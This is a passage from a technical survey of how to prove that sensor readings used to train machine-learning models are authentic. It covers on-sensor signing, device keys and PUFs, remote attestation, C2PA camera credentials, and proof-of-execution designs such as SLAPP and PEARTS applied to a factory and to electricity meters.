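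Haider and Rinner, in *Securing Cloud-Based IoT Applications with Trustworthy Sensing*, then built a prototype camera. It joined an OV5642, a five-megapixel image sensor, to a Zynq-7010, a chip that combines two ARM processor cores with programmable logic. The Zynq played the part of the sensor's controller. For each frame it computed a MAC, signed the MAC with the private key, and released the frame with its signature and certificate. Haider and Rinner (2018), in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, gave these figures for frames of 640 by 480 pixels:

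| Overhead | Amount | Source of the overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per frame | 8.77 ms | 2.5 ms for the MAC and 6.27 ms for the signature |
| Storage | 233 bytes | 1,381 bits of data for rebuilding the key and a 480-bit certificate |
| Logic | 1,384 gates | The circuit that generates a 160-bit key |

The prototype took 8.77 milliseconds to sign a frame, so it could sign 114 frames a second, several times as many as the image sensor delivered. The earlier paper compared its signing time with the 1.92 seconds that Dua and colleagues' TPM unit took in 2009, but their hardware differed so much that the comparison is of little use for judging the designs themselves.

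Haider and Rinner's measurements don't establish their conclusion that the overhead was insignificant even on low-end sensors. The 1,384 gates cover only the key generator. The signing ran on a 666 MHz processor core, which is far faster than most sensor microcontrollers. They tested key generation on slower chips, including an 8-bit microcontroller at 8 MHz, but report signing times only for the Zynq. The gate count is also uncertain, because the earlier paper gives 2,210 gates for a 128-bit key and the later one gives 1,108. A 160-bit elliptic-curve key also provides at most about 80 bits of security, below the 112 bits that US federal standards now require, so a current product would need a longer key, and signing would probably take longer.

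The prototype's image sensor, the OV5642, and the Zynq are also still separate chips on connected boards, and an attacker could feed false pictures into the connection between them. Haider and Rinner say that physical tampering would change the chip's fingerprint and so spoil the key. That may be true of tampering with the Zynq, but replacing the image sensor would leave the Zynq and its key intact. They also assumed that attackers would not bother to alter the firmware of individual sensors while it ran, a risky assumption when a few sensors are enough to poison a model.

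For cameras that must analyse video before sending it, Haider and Rinner moved signing to the end of processing and tried to secure the whole device. Their "secure node" used the same two chips. When it detected motion, it encrypted each frame and signed the clip as a whole. The whole process took 27 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for the sensor's 30 frames per second, and the signature and timestamp added only 52 bytes to each clip. But the node's security depended on a full Linux system, which has much more code than a sensor's firmware.

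### Products on sale

Few products for developers offer signed readings. In March 2025, the chipmaker Analog Devices (2025) announced one, an early-access kit called Data Provenance, with hardware and software available from 25 April. The kit attaches metadata and a cryptographic proof to sensor data so that later users can check the data's origin and integrity. The company lists machine-learning models among the uses.

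Analog Devices' *Enabling a signal chain Trust Framework from point of creation* contrasts signing data where they are created with older designs that secure only the network connection. The contrast is fair, because a secure connection protects data in transit but leaves nothing to check once they are in storage. However, "point of creation" doesn't specify which chip signs the data. Analog Devices' *Building a Trusted Edge Framework* describes the data as coming from devices based on microcontrollers, which suggests that the microcontroller signs them, not the sensing chip. A buyer should ask whether the analog-to-digital converter is on the same chip as the microcontroller or connected to it by an unprotected wire.

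The kit also relies on a service the company calls a Trust Entity, which stores the data and lets applications verify them. If the training team relies on this service's verification instead of checking the signatures itself, it has to trust whoever runs the service. The company still describes the kit as an evaluation program, so a factory could use it to test the approach but might not be able to equip 200 machines with it.

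Authenticated camera links are closer to being ordinary commercial products. Synopsys, which sells ready-made circuit designs to chipmakers, offers one that implements the MIPI data protection at up to 60 gigabits a second. The design has to be built into a new processor, so camera owners can't add it to one they already have.

### Signing on the sensor chip

Prototypes have moved signing closer to the point of measurement. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes a single chip with a voltage sensor, a hashing unit and a signing unit. The chip hashes data continuously as they arrive and signs the hashes, which the system uploads to a trusted public repository. The researchers tested it by recording the electrical signals of heart muscle cells. They made it with 180-nanometre technology, which dates from around 1999, so the design does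 not depend on the most advanced factories.

If everything is on one chip, there is no exposed wire between the converter and the signer. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an announcement from one of the institutes involved, claims that this prevents tampering with the data before the chip secures them. The claim holds for digital data if the chip works as designed, but anyone who can reach the electrodes can still apply a false voltage.

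The extra circuitry can be small if a shared key is acceptable. *A Lightweight Cryptographic System for Implantable Biosensors* describes an implantable sensor whose security core occupies the area of only 1,550 simple logic gates. The sensor uses authenticated encryption, which relies on a shared key, so its proof is closer to a MAC than to a digital signature, even though the sensor is described as signing its data.

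Even on these chips, the signature does not cover the analogue part before the converter. A signature algorithm needs exact bits, but noise makes an analogue voltage slightly different every time, so signing has to wait until the converter has produced a number. Researchers have designed pixels that encrypt their own output and amplifier circuits that add a kind of signature to an analogue signal, but have tested them mainly in simulation. Such circuits could protect the signal on its way to the converter, but that protection would still start after the sensing element, which has to stay exposed to what it measures.

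## Giving each device a key and checking its software

Wherever in a device the signing happens, the device needs its own key and a way to show which software can use that key.

### The life of a device key

A manufacturer can generate a key on its own computers and copy it into the device, but anyone who can read those computers or intercept data on the production line can copy the key too. Encrypting the key doesn't solve this, because the device needs another key to decrypt it, and somebody has to install that one as well. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the keys' security ultimately depends on physical protection, such as a secure area inside a chip or a building with locked doors. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), the internet standard for attestation reports, allows for a courier who carries keys in encrypted portable memory.

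The device can instead generate the key itself and never release the private half. It then needs good random numbers, which a simple chip may lack when it first powers up. Two devices that start from the same number will generate the same key. The public half also needs protection, because an attacker on the production line could replace it with his own before the manufacturer signs the certificate. The manufacturer would then certify a key that the attacker controls.

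Giving a whole product line the same key is the worst shortcut, because anyone who extracts it from one sensor can forge readings from all 200. The operator then can't withdraw the key without also rejecting every genuine reading. With separate keys, an attacker has to extract a key from each sensor they want to imitate. Jang, like Friedman, gives each camera its own key, and links that key to a certificate from the manufacturer.

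That certificate shows that a sensor is genuine, but anyone can buy a genuine sensor of the same model. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, and so can't admit every healthy laptop of that make. The factory likewise has to enrol each sensor, recording its public key, the machine it monitors and the date it started. A mistake in this record can do as much harm as a forgery. If a fitter registers sensor 117 on one fan but mounts it on the next one, its signatures will still be valid, but its data will be labelled as coming from the wrong fan.

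Software updates change the hashes sensors report. If the operator approves the new version too late, healthy sensors fail the check and the training set loses their data. If the operator never withdraws approval of the old version, an intruder can reinstall it and exploit a bug that the update fixed. Secure boot alone won't prevent this, because the manufacturer's signature on the old version is genuine. The device also has to refuse any version older than the one it last ran.

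Some devices tie their keys to their software. In a design called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), the device computes a new secret at each start:

secret for the next program = F(device secret, H(next program))

where F is a one-way function and H is a hash. A modified program gets a different secret, so it can't derive the keys of the program it replaced. A legitimate update changes the keys too, and the new ones need certificates.

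If the factory sells sensor 117 but leaves it on the list of enrolled devices, the new owner's readings will still pass the check, so an attacker could add data to the training set by buying second-hand equipment. Lundblade and colleagues provide both a permanent device identifier and "semipermanent" identifiers, which can change when a device changes hands. The factory can do the same with keys. It certifies a working key that the sensor generates at enrolment, then erases that key and ends the enrolment when it sells the sensor.

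A discarded sensor can also keep signing readings, so the factory should erase its private key and record a date after which no reading from it counts. The factory must still keep the public key and certificate to check stored readings, but those checks can fail once the certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) shows a signed image from an Arizona government pilot that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A training set may stay in use for much longer than a year. The verifier should therefore check whether the certificate was valid when the device signed the reading, which requires a trustworthy record of the signing time.

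### Four ways to hold the key

A **secure element** is a small tamper-resistant chip, like the one in a bank card. Like a TPM, it keeps keys and signs on request, but a TPM also stores measurements of the software that has started. The other two options are to keep the key in a TEE's protected storage or to derive it from a **physical unclonable function (PUF)**, a kind of chip fingerprint, as Haider and Rinner's camera did.

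| Key storage | Added cost | Power | Resistance to extraction | Fit with small devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | One small chip | Low: the chip can sleep between signatures | High: manufacturers design it against physical attack | Good for new designs |
| TPM | One chip, usually dearer than a secure element | Higher: manufacturers build it mainly for computers | High | Better for gateways than for battery-powered sensors |
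| TEE storage | None if the processor has a TEE | Little extra | Moderate: keeps out malware but may not stop someone who opens the chip | Good, but many cheap microcontrollers have no TEE |
| PUF | Little if it uses existing memory | A short computation at each start | High while the device is off; afterwards it depends on what protects the working memory | Good, after tests for temperature and ageing |

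These rankings are rough because products vary and prices depend on quantity. Birkholz and colleagues also treat a TEE as moderate protection. They reserve the highest grade for hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip, disturbs its power supply or infers the key from its power use. At the other extreme, a device as simple as a Bluetooth speaker may be protected only by its sturdy housing.

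A TEE may be enough for sensors inside a locked factory. A microphone at a public junction, or a device whose owner gains from false data, needs a secure element or something equally hard to open. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection, describes PUFs as a promising compromise for large numbers of devices. However, the device rebuilds its key in working memory, and malware that can read that memory can copy the key, so a PUF still needs a TEE or similar isolation.

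### A stable key from noisy memory

A common type of PUF uses SRAM, the working memory that most digital chips already have. Each memory cell holds one bit. When the chip powers up, before any program writes to the memory, slight differences between a cell's transistors push it towards 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way each time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. But some cells are almost evenly balanced, and their starting values can change with temperature, voltage or as the chip ages. One wrong bit makes a signing key useless, so the device has to correct these errors.

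At manufacture, the device reads its pattern of cells, w, and chooses a random secret. It encodes the secret with an error-correcting code to get a codeword, c, and stores

h = w ⊕ c

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Engineers call h the helper data. At a later start the device reads a slightly different pattern, w′, and computes w′ ⊕ h. The result is c with an error wherever a cell has flipped. The code removes the errors, and the device recovers the secret and derives its key from it.

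The simplest code repeats each bit of the secret. With five cells and a secret bit of 1, it works like this:

cells at manufacture: 10110

codeword: 11111

helper data: 01001

cells at a later start: 10010 (the third cell has flipped)

cells ⊕ helper data: 11011, so the majority vote gives 1

Five cells per bit would be too few. If each cell independently has a one-in-ten chance of flipping, a device with a 128-bit secret would fail on about two starts in three. With 25 cells per bit, it would fail about once in 48,000 starts and use 3,200 cells, or 400 bytes of memory, though better codes need fewer cells.

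The helper data need not be secret as long as the cells are unbiased. An attacker who reads 01001 learns that the cells were either 10110 or 01001, but not which. But if 70 percent of the chip's cells start as 1, 10110 is the better guess and is right 70 percent of the time. The manufacturer therefore has to measure this bias and allow for it. Ageing is harder to test, because the helper data are recorded when the chip is new and the sensor may then spend years on a hot motor. If too many cells flipped, the sensor would be unable to sign, and the factory would lose that sensor's data.

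### Remote attestation step by step

Birkholz and colleagues call the device the **attester**. The **verifier** checks its report, and the **relying party** decides what to do with the result. In the factory, one server can be both verifier and relying party. A company that buys data from many factories might instead use the sensor manufacturer's verifier, since the manufacturer knows which software it has released.

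The report can take the form of an **Entity Attestation Token (EAT)**, a signed list of statements, or claims, about the device. For sensor 117, the exchange works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a challenge containing a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. A protected part of the sensor, isolated from the software it reports on, collects the hashes of the programs that have started.
3. It puts the nonce, the sensor's identifier, the software version and the hashes into a token, and signs the token with an attestation key.
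4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with approved ones, known as reference values. It should also check that debugging is off, because someone with a debugger could change readings while the approved software runs.
5. The verifier signs its result, and the relying party applies its own rule. It might accept the sensor's data, set them aside or send a technician.

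The attestation key signs the token, but a different key may sign the readings. If so, the token should identify that key. Otherwise, an attacker could use a healthy sensor to answer the challenge and a compromised one to supply the data.

Even a fresh token may contain hashes computed when the sensor last started, months earlier. Challenges are also awkward for a battery-powered sensor that sleeps most of the time. The sensor could put the time in the token instead, but this requires a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Alternatively, a server can periodically broadcast a new identifier to all the sensors. Each sensor includes the latest identifier in its token, and the verifier rejects tokens with old ones.

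A standard format also provides little information about security. Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum level of protection, so a token signed with a key in ordinary software can look the same as one signed in a secure element. The relying party has to learn which kind of key was used from the manufacturer or a certification scheme.

### Attestation on a microcontroller

*Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) measures the overhead on a small device, the STM32H573, a 250 MHz microcontroller with a TEE. The microcontroller ran models that detect machine faults from sound. It produced a platform token, signed with the chipmaker's key, and a model token, which described the machine-learning model and was signed with the device manufacturer's key. The model token included a hash of the platform token, so nobody could combine tokens from different devices undetected.

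| Item | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Platform token | 547 bytes | 15.2 ms |
| Basic model token | 537 bytes | Not given separately |
| Both tokens, including the link between them | 1,084 bytes | 27.8 ms |

Adding a description of the model's layers increased the model token to between 4,218 and 9,468 bytes, depending on the encoding. Attestation could then take up to six times as long as one run of the model, which the researchers put at 15 to 20 milliseconds.

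The 27.8-millisecond figure excludes the checks against replayed requests. It also assumes that the device stored the model's hash during setup, so the token identifies the model that was installed, which may not be the one in memory now. The slower version hashes the model again, but the ordinary application appears to pass the model to the TEE for hashing, so a compromised application might pass the approved model while running another.

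A vibration sensor that only collects data has no model to report, so it needs only the platform token. If each of the factory's 200 sensors sent one every hour, they would add 2.6 megabytes a day to 10.4 gigabytes of readings. This doesn't include signing the readings, which happens more often. Memory is a larger obstacle, because the chipmaker's security software took up 360 kilobytes of flash and 140 kilobytes of working memory. The chipmaker also supplies that software encrypted, which makes it hard for outsiders to inspect. Many cheaper chips can't run this design because they lack an unchangeable root of trust or a TEE.

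The sample token in the paper also shows why step 4 matters. Its security status indicates that somebody could still debug part of the device, which is normal for a development board. But a verifier that checked only the signature would accept the same status from a sensor in the field.

### C2PA and its assurance levels

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes a common format for signed provenance of photos, video and audio. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, each statement about a file, such as which device captured it or how someone edited it, is called an assertion. The camera or editing program gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature form the file's manifest.

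A manifest is only as reliable as the product that signs it, so the coalition set up a conformance programme in 2025. Applicants must document how their product generates and stores keys and prevents misuse, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Of the programme's two assurance levels, Level 1 is the more flexible. Level 2 requires hardware-backed key storage and "dynamic security evidence", according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by the certificate issuer SSL.com. The kind of remote attestation described above could supply this evidence.

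A data buyer should read the level from each photo's signing certificate instead of relying on the product's listing, because an individual device may have a lower level than the product's maximum.

Golaszewski and colleagues analysed the standard's security and found that certification depends largely on what applicants report about themselves, with nobody examining the source code or testing how the product functions. They also found that the standard makes checks for revoked certificates optional. Level 2 is therefore useful evidence about a camera's design, but a weak guarantee that the manufacturer built it correctly.

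### The Pixel 10 camera

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the process. The phone generates its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip certified as highly resistant to key extraction. Before issuing a certificate, Google's certificate authority asks for an attestation of the new key. The authority uses the attestation to check that the security chip created the key, that the phone is genuine and started an approved version of Android, and that the request came from the genuine camera app. The attestation also shows how recently the phone received security patches. DICE supports this chain of evidence from the moment the phone starts.

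In internet standards terminology, the phone is the attester, the certificate authority is the verifier, and anyone who later checks the photo is a relying party. The certificate contains the result of the check, so a data buyer never has to contact the phone.

The hardware protects the key better than it protects the picture. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the system also depends on the integrity of the app and operating system, and on up-to-date security patches.

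The phone also keeps its own trusted time, using a clock in an isolated part of the processor. The clock synchronises with a trusted source while the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone has power. The phone can therefore sign a timestamp for a photo taken offline, and a verifier can later confirm that the certificate was still valid at that time.

However, Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's signed data don't refer to the separate timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without invalidating the signature. They also changed the GPS location in a Pixel 10 Pro photo without detection, because the phone doesn't sign the location, so that it can be removed later for privacy. Either field may therefore be false in photos that are grouped by date or place to train a model. The factory's sensors avoid the timestamp problem by signing the time together with the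 reading.

### One key per photo or one key per device

Each Pixel key signs exactly one photo. If one key signed them all, anyone could match a photo posted anonymously with one posted under the photographer's real name. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that not all creators want to be identified. To avoid recording who requests certificates, Google uses attestation instead of user accounts and has a policy of not logging internet addresses. The separate keys protect photographers' privacy from the public, but their privacy from Google depends partly on that policy. Even with separate keys, the faint noise pattern of an image sensor can help specialists match photos to a camera.

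The same design causes trouble for a data buyer. Suppose a company buys street photos to train a model that recognises vehicles, and one contributor submits 48 staged photos of trucks. The company sees 48 valid certificates for 48 different keys and can't tell whether the photos came from one phone or 48, so it can't limit the number of photos per phone or group them by phone to look for poisoning. If it discovers that one photo is staged, it can't use the keys to find the other 47.

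This conflict doesn't arise in the factory, because a fan's readings aren't private and each sensor can use the same key for years. Using a new key for every one-second block would also require more than 17 million certificates a day. Household electricity meters and wearable sensors are harder cases, because their readings can reveal how someone lives.

Lundblade and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the device gives each buyer a different identifier:

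identifier for this buyer = H(buyer's identity ‖ device's permanent identifier)

The buyer must first prove its identity to the device. The buyer can then group everything that one device sends, but two buyers who compare their records won't find matching identifiers.

The hash should include a secret that never leaves the device, because a buyer could otherwise guess the permanent identifier. The standard's example of a permanent identifier is a 48-bit network address, whose first 24 bits usually identify the manufacturer. A buyer who knows those bits has only about 16.8 million possibilities to try, which takes a computer seconds. The device also needs a separate signing key for each buyer. Otherwise, buyers could compare public keys and discover that they are dealing with the same device, which the hashed identifier is meant to hide.

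People usually take photos before any buyer exists, so the phone would have to add its identifier for that buyer at upload and prove that it had also signed the original. The identifier distinguishes devices, not people, so a contributor with ten phones would still look like ten contributors.

Lundblade and colleagues also allow a device to use its permanent identifier if the user agrees, for instance in a licence agreement. This may be the simplest solution for paid contributors, who would register a phone with the buyer, use one key for the photos they sell, and keep the unlinkable keys for everything else.

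## Proving that the approved code produced the reading

Suppose the radio code on sensor 117 has a bug that lets an overlong message overwrite part of the sensor's working memory. The sensor starts with approved software and passes attestation. Ten minutes later, an intruder sends an overlong message, takes control of the running program and halves every reading from a failing fan. The program stored in flash memory never changes, so the sensor passes the next attestation too, and it signs the false readings with its genuine key.

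Attestation doesn't show what a device does after loading its software, and keeping the key in a TEE doesn't help if an attacker hijacks the program that supplies the readings. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes point out in *SLAPP* that operators often install many devices of the same type, so one bug can let an attacker into all of them. In the factory, that could mean all 200 sensors.

### The four steps of a proof of execution

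A **proof of execution** is evidence that a specified piece of code ran from start to finish on a device and produced a given output. APEX, a 2020 design that Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes helped to create, brought such proofs to simple microcontrollers. For a reading from sensor 117, the exchange has four steps:

1. The server sends an authenticated request that contains a fresh challenge and names the function to run, in this case the one that reads the accelerometer.
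2. The sensor's root of trust checks the request and runs the function. It then computes a signature or MAC over the function's code, the challenge, the output and a record of whether the run went correctly.
3. The sensor returns the output and the proof.
4. The server checks that the proof matches the approved code, its own challenge and the output.

The intruder in sensor 117 now has a harder task. If he changes the function, its hash no longer matches. If he changes the output afterwards, the proof no longer matches it. If he invents a reading without running the function, he has no proof to send.

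He could still try to interfere while the function runs. To prevent this, APEX forbids interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task and run another. According to *ASAP* (2022), a later design that relaxes this rule, an interrupt could hand control to malicious code in the middle of the run. APEX also forbids anything other than the function, including the circuits that copy data without involving the processor, from writing to the function's data.

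A rubber pad under a sensor would still produce a false reading with a valid proof. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes repeat an earlier claim that such proofs make it possible to build "sensors that cannot lie", but this is true only of the sensor's software. They also assume that the proven function has no exploitable bugs of its own, which is reasonable for a few dozen lines that read an accelerometer but riskier for a training program.

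### Why training on the device needs more

The factory's sensors can send their raw readings to a server, but readings from household electricity meters are private. **Federated learning** leaves such readings on the device. The server sends out its current model, each device trains it on local readings, and the devices return only the adjusted models. The server then combines them:

new W = W + η × (average of Oᵢ − W over all devices)

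where W is the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), Oᵢ is the weights that device i returns, and η sets how far the server moves towards the average.

Malware on a meter can poison this process by changing the stored readings or by returning false weights. It can also magnify a false change to outweigh the other devices' contributions. If 100 devices take part and η is 1, multiplying the change by 100 cancels the effect of the averaging. The server can't look for suspicious readings because the process is designed to keep the readings from it.

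An ordinary proof of execution doesn't solve this, because it relies on the function needing nothing from outside the device or from earlier runs. Training needs inputs from both. The server supplies the weights and training settings, and malware could substitute others before the approved code starts. The readings come from earlier runs of the function that reads the meter, and malware could edit them between runs. For public data, the device could send its saved readings to the server with a proof and receive them back as an input to the next run, but private readings have to stay on the device.

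### SLAPP step by step

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes call their solution a **proof of stateful execution**. It shows that a function F ran with the server's input I and the device's saved data S, and produced the output O. It also shows that nothing changed S after the last approved run, and it reveals nothing about S to the server beyond what O does.

Their design, SLAPP, uses TrustZone-M, ARM's TEE for microcontrollers. F itself runs in the ordinary part of the processor. The protected part contains three short functions. Execute checks the request, starts F and makes the proof. CheckState tests whether the saved data are the ones that the last approved run left behind, and SetState records the new version. The protocol works as follows:

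1. The server adds one to a counter, c, and signs its request: Sign(server's key, H(F, I, c)).
2. Execute checks the signature and confirms that c is higher than in any request it has accepted before, so that nobody can replay an old one.
3. Execute disables interrupts and hashes the entire ordinary program memory together with the request: h = H(program memory, F, I, c). It then starts F.
4. F passes its saved data, s, to CheckState. The check succeeds if H(s) equals the hash in the protected part.
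5. F does its work and passes the updated data, s′, to SetState. If the earlier check succeeded, SetState replaces the stored hash with H(s′).
6. F returns O. If CheckState failed, Execute stops without making a proof. Otherwise it computes Sign(device's key, H(h, O)), enables interrupts again and returns the output with this proof.
7. The server has its own copy of the approved program memory, so it can recompute h and check the proof.

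The readings stay in ordinary memory, where malware can reach them, and only their hash needs protection. If malware changes even one stored reading, CheckState fails and the meter can't take part in training, but the false reading doesn't reach the model.

The server also has to inspect F's code in advance to confirm that F calls CheckState at the start and SetState at the end, and that it never turns interrupts back on. Execute makes no proof if F calls CheckState and the check fails, but it would still make one for an F that never called CheckState. The hash in step 3 ties each proof to the code that the server inspected.

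Federated learning needs three kinds of proven run. Setup empties the dataset, Collect reads the meter and adds one reading, and Train adjusts the server's weights using the saved readings. Each run starts from the hash that the previous one left, which links the initial empty dataset to the final weights.

### Two tests with electricity meters

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes built SLAPP on a development board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 processor. With a simple test function, a proof took 0.67 seconds using a MAC, about 1 second using the common signature method ECDSA, and about 20 seconds using SPHINCS+, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. They then connected the board to an energy meter and used the MAC version for two realistic tasks.

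In one task, the meter added random noise to each reading before sending it, a technique called local differential privacy. The meter represents a reading as a row of bits, one for each possible value, with a single 1 at the true value. It replaces each bit with a coin toss with probability f, and saves the result for use whenever the same reading recurs. Before each report it adds noise again, sending a 1 with probability p where the saved bit is 1 and with probability q where it is 0. The electricity company can then estimate how many households have reading x:

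estimated share = (c/n − q − f(p − q)/2) ÷ ((1 − f)(p − q))

where c is the number of reports with a 1 at x, and n is the total number of reports.

This correction for noise also magnifies the effect of forged reports. With f = 0.5, p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, a hijacked meter that always sends a 1 at x adds as much to the estimate as 2.5 honest households with that reading. A single noisy report looks much the same whether it is honest or forged, which makes proof that the approved code added the noise particularly valuable.

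The other task was to predict electricity demand an hour ahead. The meter collected 120 hourly readings over five days, then made five passes over them to train a neural network with one layer of eight neurons.

| Proven run | Checking the request and hashing program memory | Running the function | Whole exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, noisy readings | 660 ms | 7 ms | 687 ms |
| Collect, noisy readings | 660 ms | 9 ms | 684 ms |
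| Setup, forecasting | 652 ms | 8 ms | 682 ms |
| Collect, forecasting | 654 ms | 8 ms | 682 ms |
| Train, forecasting | 651 ms | 3,067 ms | 3,756 ms |

Preparation takes about 96 percent of the time in a collection run, nearly all of it spent hashing 256 kilobytes of program memory, so a device with a smaller program would finish sooner. The server checked and combined the results of 500 devices in less than a second.

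Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also simulated six attacks, all of which SLAPP detected. Four targeted the noisy readings by corrupting the setup code, the collection code, the saved data or the final report. The other two targeted the forecasting task by changing the stored readings before training or the weights afterward.

### What the overhead and detection figures mean

SLAPP's reported overhead of under 1 percent is relative to a design that also proves execution but runs F inside the TEE. That design takes 682 milliseconds for a forecasting collection run. Running F outside the TEE therefore adds almost no time, and it reduces the amount of trusted code. For the forecasting task, the protected program takes up 17.4 kilobytes of flash in SLAPP and 71.3 kilobytes in the alternative.

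The proof added about 0.6 seconds, or 2.6 percent, to some 23 seconds of ordinary federated training on datasets equivalent to 2.8 to 14 months of hourly readings. Hashing program memory takes the same time however long training lasts, so it adds proportionally more to short runs. In the five-day forecasting task, preparation took 0.65 seconds and training took 3.07, an overhead of about 21 percent. With SPHINCS+, making the proof would take almost as long as the 23 seconds of training.

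The 2.6 percent figure also excludes collecting the reading from the meter. That takes 8 milliseconds without a proof and 682 milliseconds with one, about 85 times as long. The difference hardly matters for a meter that takes one reading an hour, because the whole exchange takes up only 0.02 percent of the hour.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes also claim that SLAPP separates poisoned data from authentic data with perfect accuracy. Six simulated attacks can't establish a detection rate, so the claim rests on their argument that software can't bypass the protocol. The argument is sound if the TEE works and F has no exploitable bugs, but it doesn't cover physical attacks. They recommend combining SLAPP with averaging methods that limit the influence of outlying devices to address those attacks.

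The energy meter in their prototype is a separate module, so the proof begins at the processor's input and would be just as valid if a substitute module supplied invented readings. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) aims to protect data on the way from the sensor to the processor's registers, but its design needs input circuitry made for the particular sensor.

### Proving a window of vibration readings

The factory's sensors take a reading every 10 milliseconds. A SLAPP proof takes about 670, so a sensor that proved each reading separately would miss the next 67. It has to prove a whole window of readings at once. (Signing readings in batches also saves power and bandwidth, for similar reasons.)

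Longer windows miss less of the vibration. With one-second windows, the sensor would spend 0.65 seconds hashing for every second of recording and miss about 40 percent of the vibration. With one-minute windows, it would miss about 1 percent. It could avoid even that loss if the accelerometer had a buffer that could hold the roughly 65 readings taken during hashing. The proven function should also set the accelerometer's measuring range at the start of each window, because malware could have changed it beforehand.

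However, SLAPP disables interrupts until the function finishes, so the sensor couldn't respond to its radio or run any other task for a full minute. That might be acceptable for a device that only records vibration, but not for one that also has to shut down a dangerous machine.

The pause can also upset the sensor's clock, as Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026) show in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*. Many small operating systems keep time by counting regular interrupts, called ticks. While interrupts are off, the processor can remember only one missed tick, so

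lost ticks = (ticks due during the pause) − 1

if at least one was due. In their tests, a single attestation of 256 kilobytes made the clock lose 238 milliseconds on one operating system and 202 on another. A sensor that recorded one uninterrupted minute after another would have a clock that barely moved. If the sensor took its timestamps from that clock, the factory could no longer match its recordings with the technician's notes.

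Joia Neto and colleagues fix the clock by having the TEE count the ticks and update the operating system afterwards. In a motor-control test, a 19-millisecond pause made the controller miss an update, and the motor's position was off by up to 3.2 degrees. With the correction, the motor behaved as if there had been no pause. But they note that correcting the clock doesn't help when the schedule is impossible to meet, so a task that falls due in the middle of an uninterrupted minute still runs late.

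### Allowing interrupts during a proof

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest a way to keep interrupts on. The TEE would make the program memory and the function's data read-only to other software during the run. It would also lock the interrupt table, which lists the code to run for each interrupt, and include it in the hash. They describe this as an extension of SLAPP and report no measurements of it. *ASAP* makes selected interrupt routines part of the proven code, so the function can respond to its own sensor, but it still forbids interrupts from other tasks.

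*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a system that works alongside FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small devices, without changing it. PEARTS places the proven function and its data in a separate region of memory. When an interrupt hands control to other software, the TEE locks this region and the hardware the function is using. If the other software tries to use either, the TEE records the attempt and then allows it, because blocking it might stop an urgent task. The TEE also records when each pause begins and ends. The server accepts the output only if the signed report shows no interference and no unacceptable delays.

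PEARTS hashes only the proven function and the interrupt table, using the chip's built-in hashing circuit. On the same type of processor as SLAPP's, preparation takes about 0.08 milliseconds and finishing at most 0.14. The proven task runs 10.6 to 19.8 percent slower when it is the only task, and up to 26.8 percent slower alongside eight others.

The processor could prove every vibration reading separately, because a proof takes 0.22 milliseconds and the readings are 10 milliseconds apart. The radio would be the obstacle, because the server would have to send each sensor 100 challenges a second, and each proof's log took up at least 84 bytes in the tests, compared with 6 bytes for a reading.

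Windows are still the better choice, but in PEARTS they can't be long. Each log entry has five fields and seems to take 20 bytes. If the task sleeps between readings, it pauses and resumes 100 times a second, which would add about 4,000 bytes to the log each second. The prototype reserves only 2.4 kilobytes for logs and related data, so a window could last roughly half a second. Joia Neto and colleagues suggest that the server could instead specify acceptable pauses in advance and receive a yes or no, which would remove most of the log. PEARTS has no equivalent of CheckState, so it could prove that the approved code collected the readings, but not that a later training run used them unaltered.

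If the server only needs to know what software is in memory, it can allow interrupts more cheaply. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, divide the memory into blocks, hash them in a secret random order and allow interrupts between blocks. Malware can try to escape by moving to another block each time, but it doesn't know which block comes next. If it fits in one of n blocks and moves at random, the chance that it escapes a full pass is

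(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37 percent

and after seven passes it is below 0.1 percent.

Block size is critical for a vibration sensor. A task that should run 100 times a second kept its rate with blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, but on FreeRTOS it ran only about 55 times a second with 2,048-byte blocks. A full pass with 1,024-byte blocks took about 490 milliseconds, so seven passes would take about 3.4 seconds. But even a perfect result would not reveal the attack on sensor 117, because the intruder misused the approved program without replacing it.

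For the factory, it may be simplest to put the code that reads the accelerometer inside the TEE and have the TEE sign the result. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes compared SLAPP with this design. They object that every new function makes the trusted code larger, that a bug in one function can expose everything in the TEE, and that changing a function means changing code that should stay fixed. These objections are strong for a device that trains neural networks, but much weaker for one that reads the same accelerometer for ten years.

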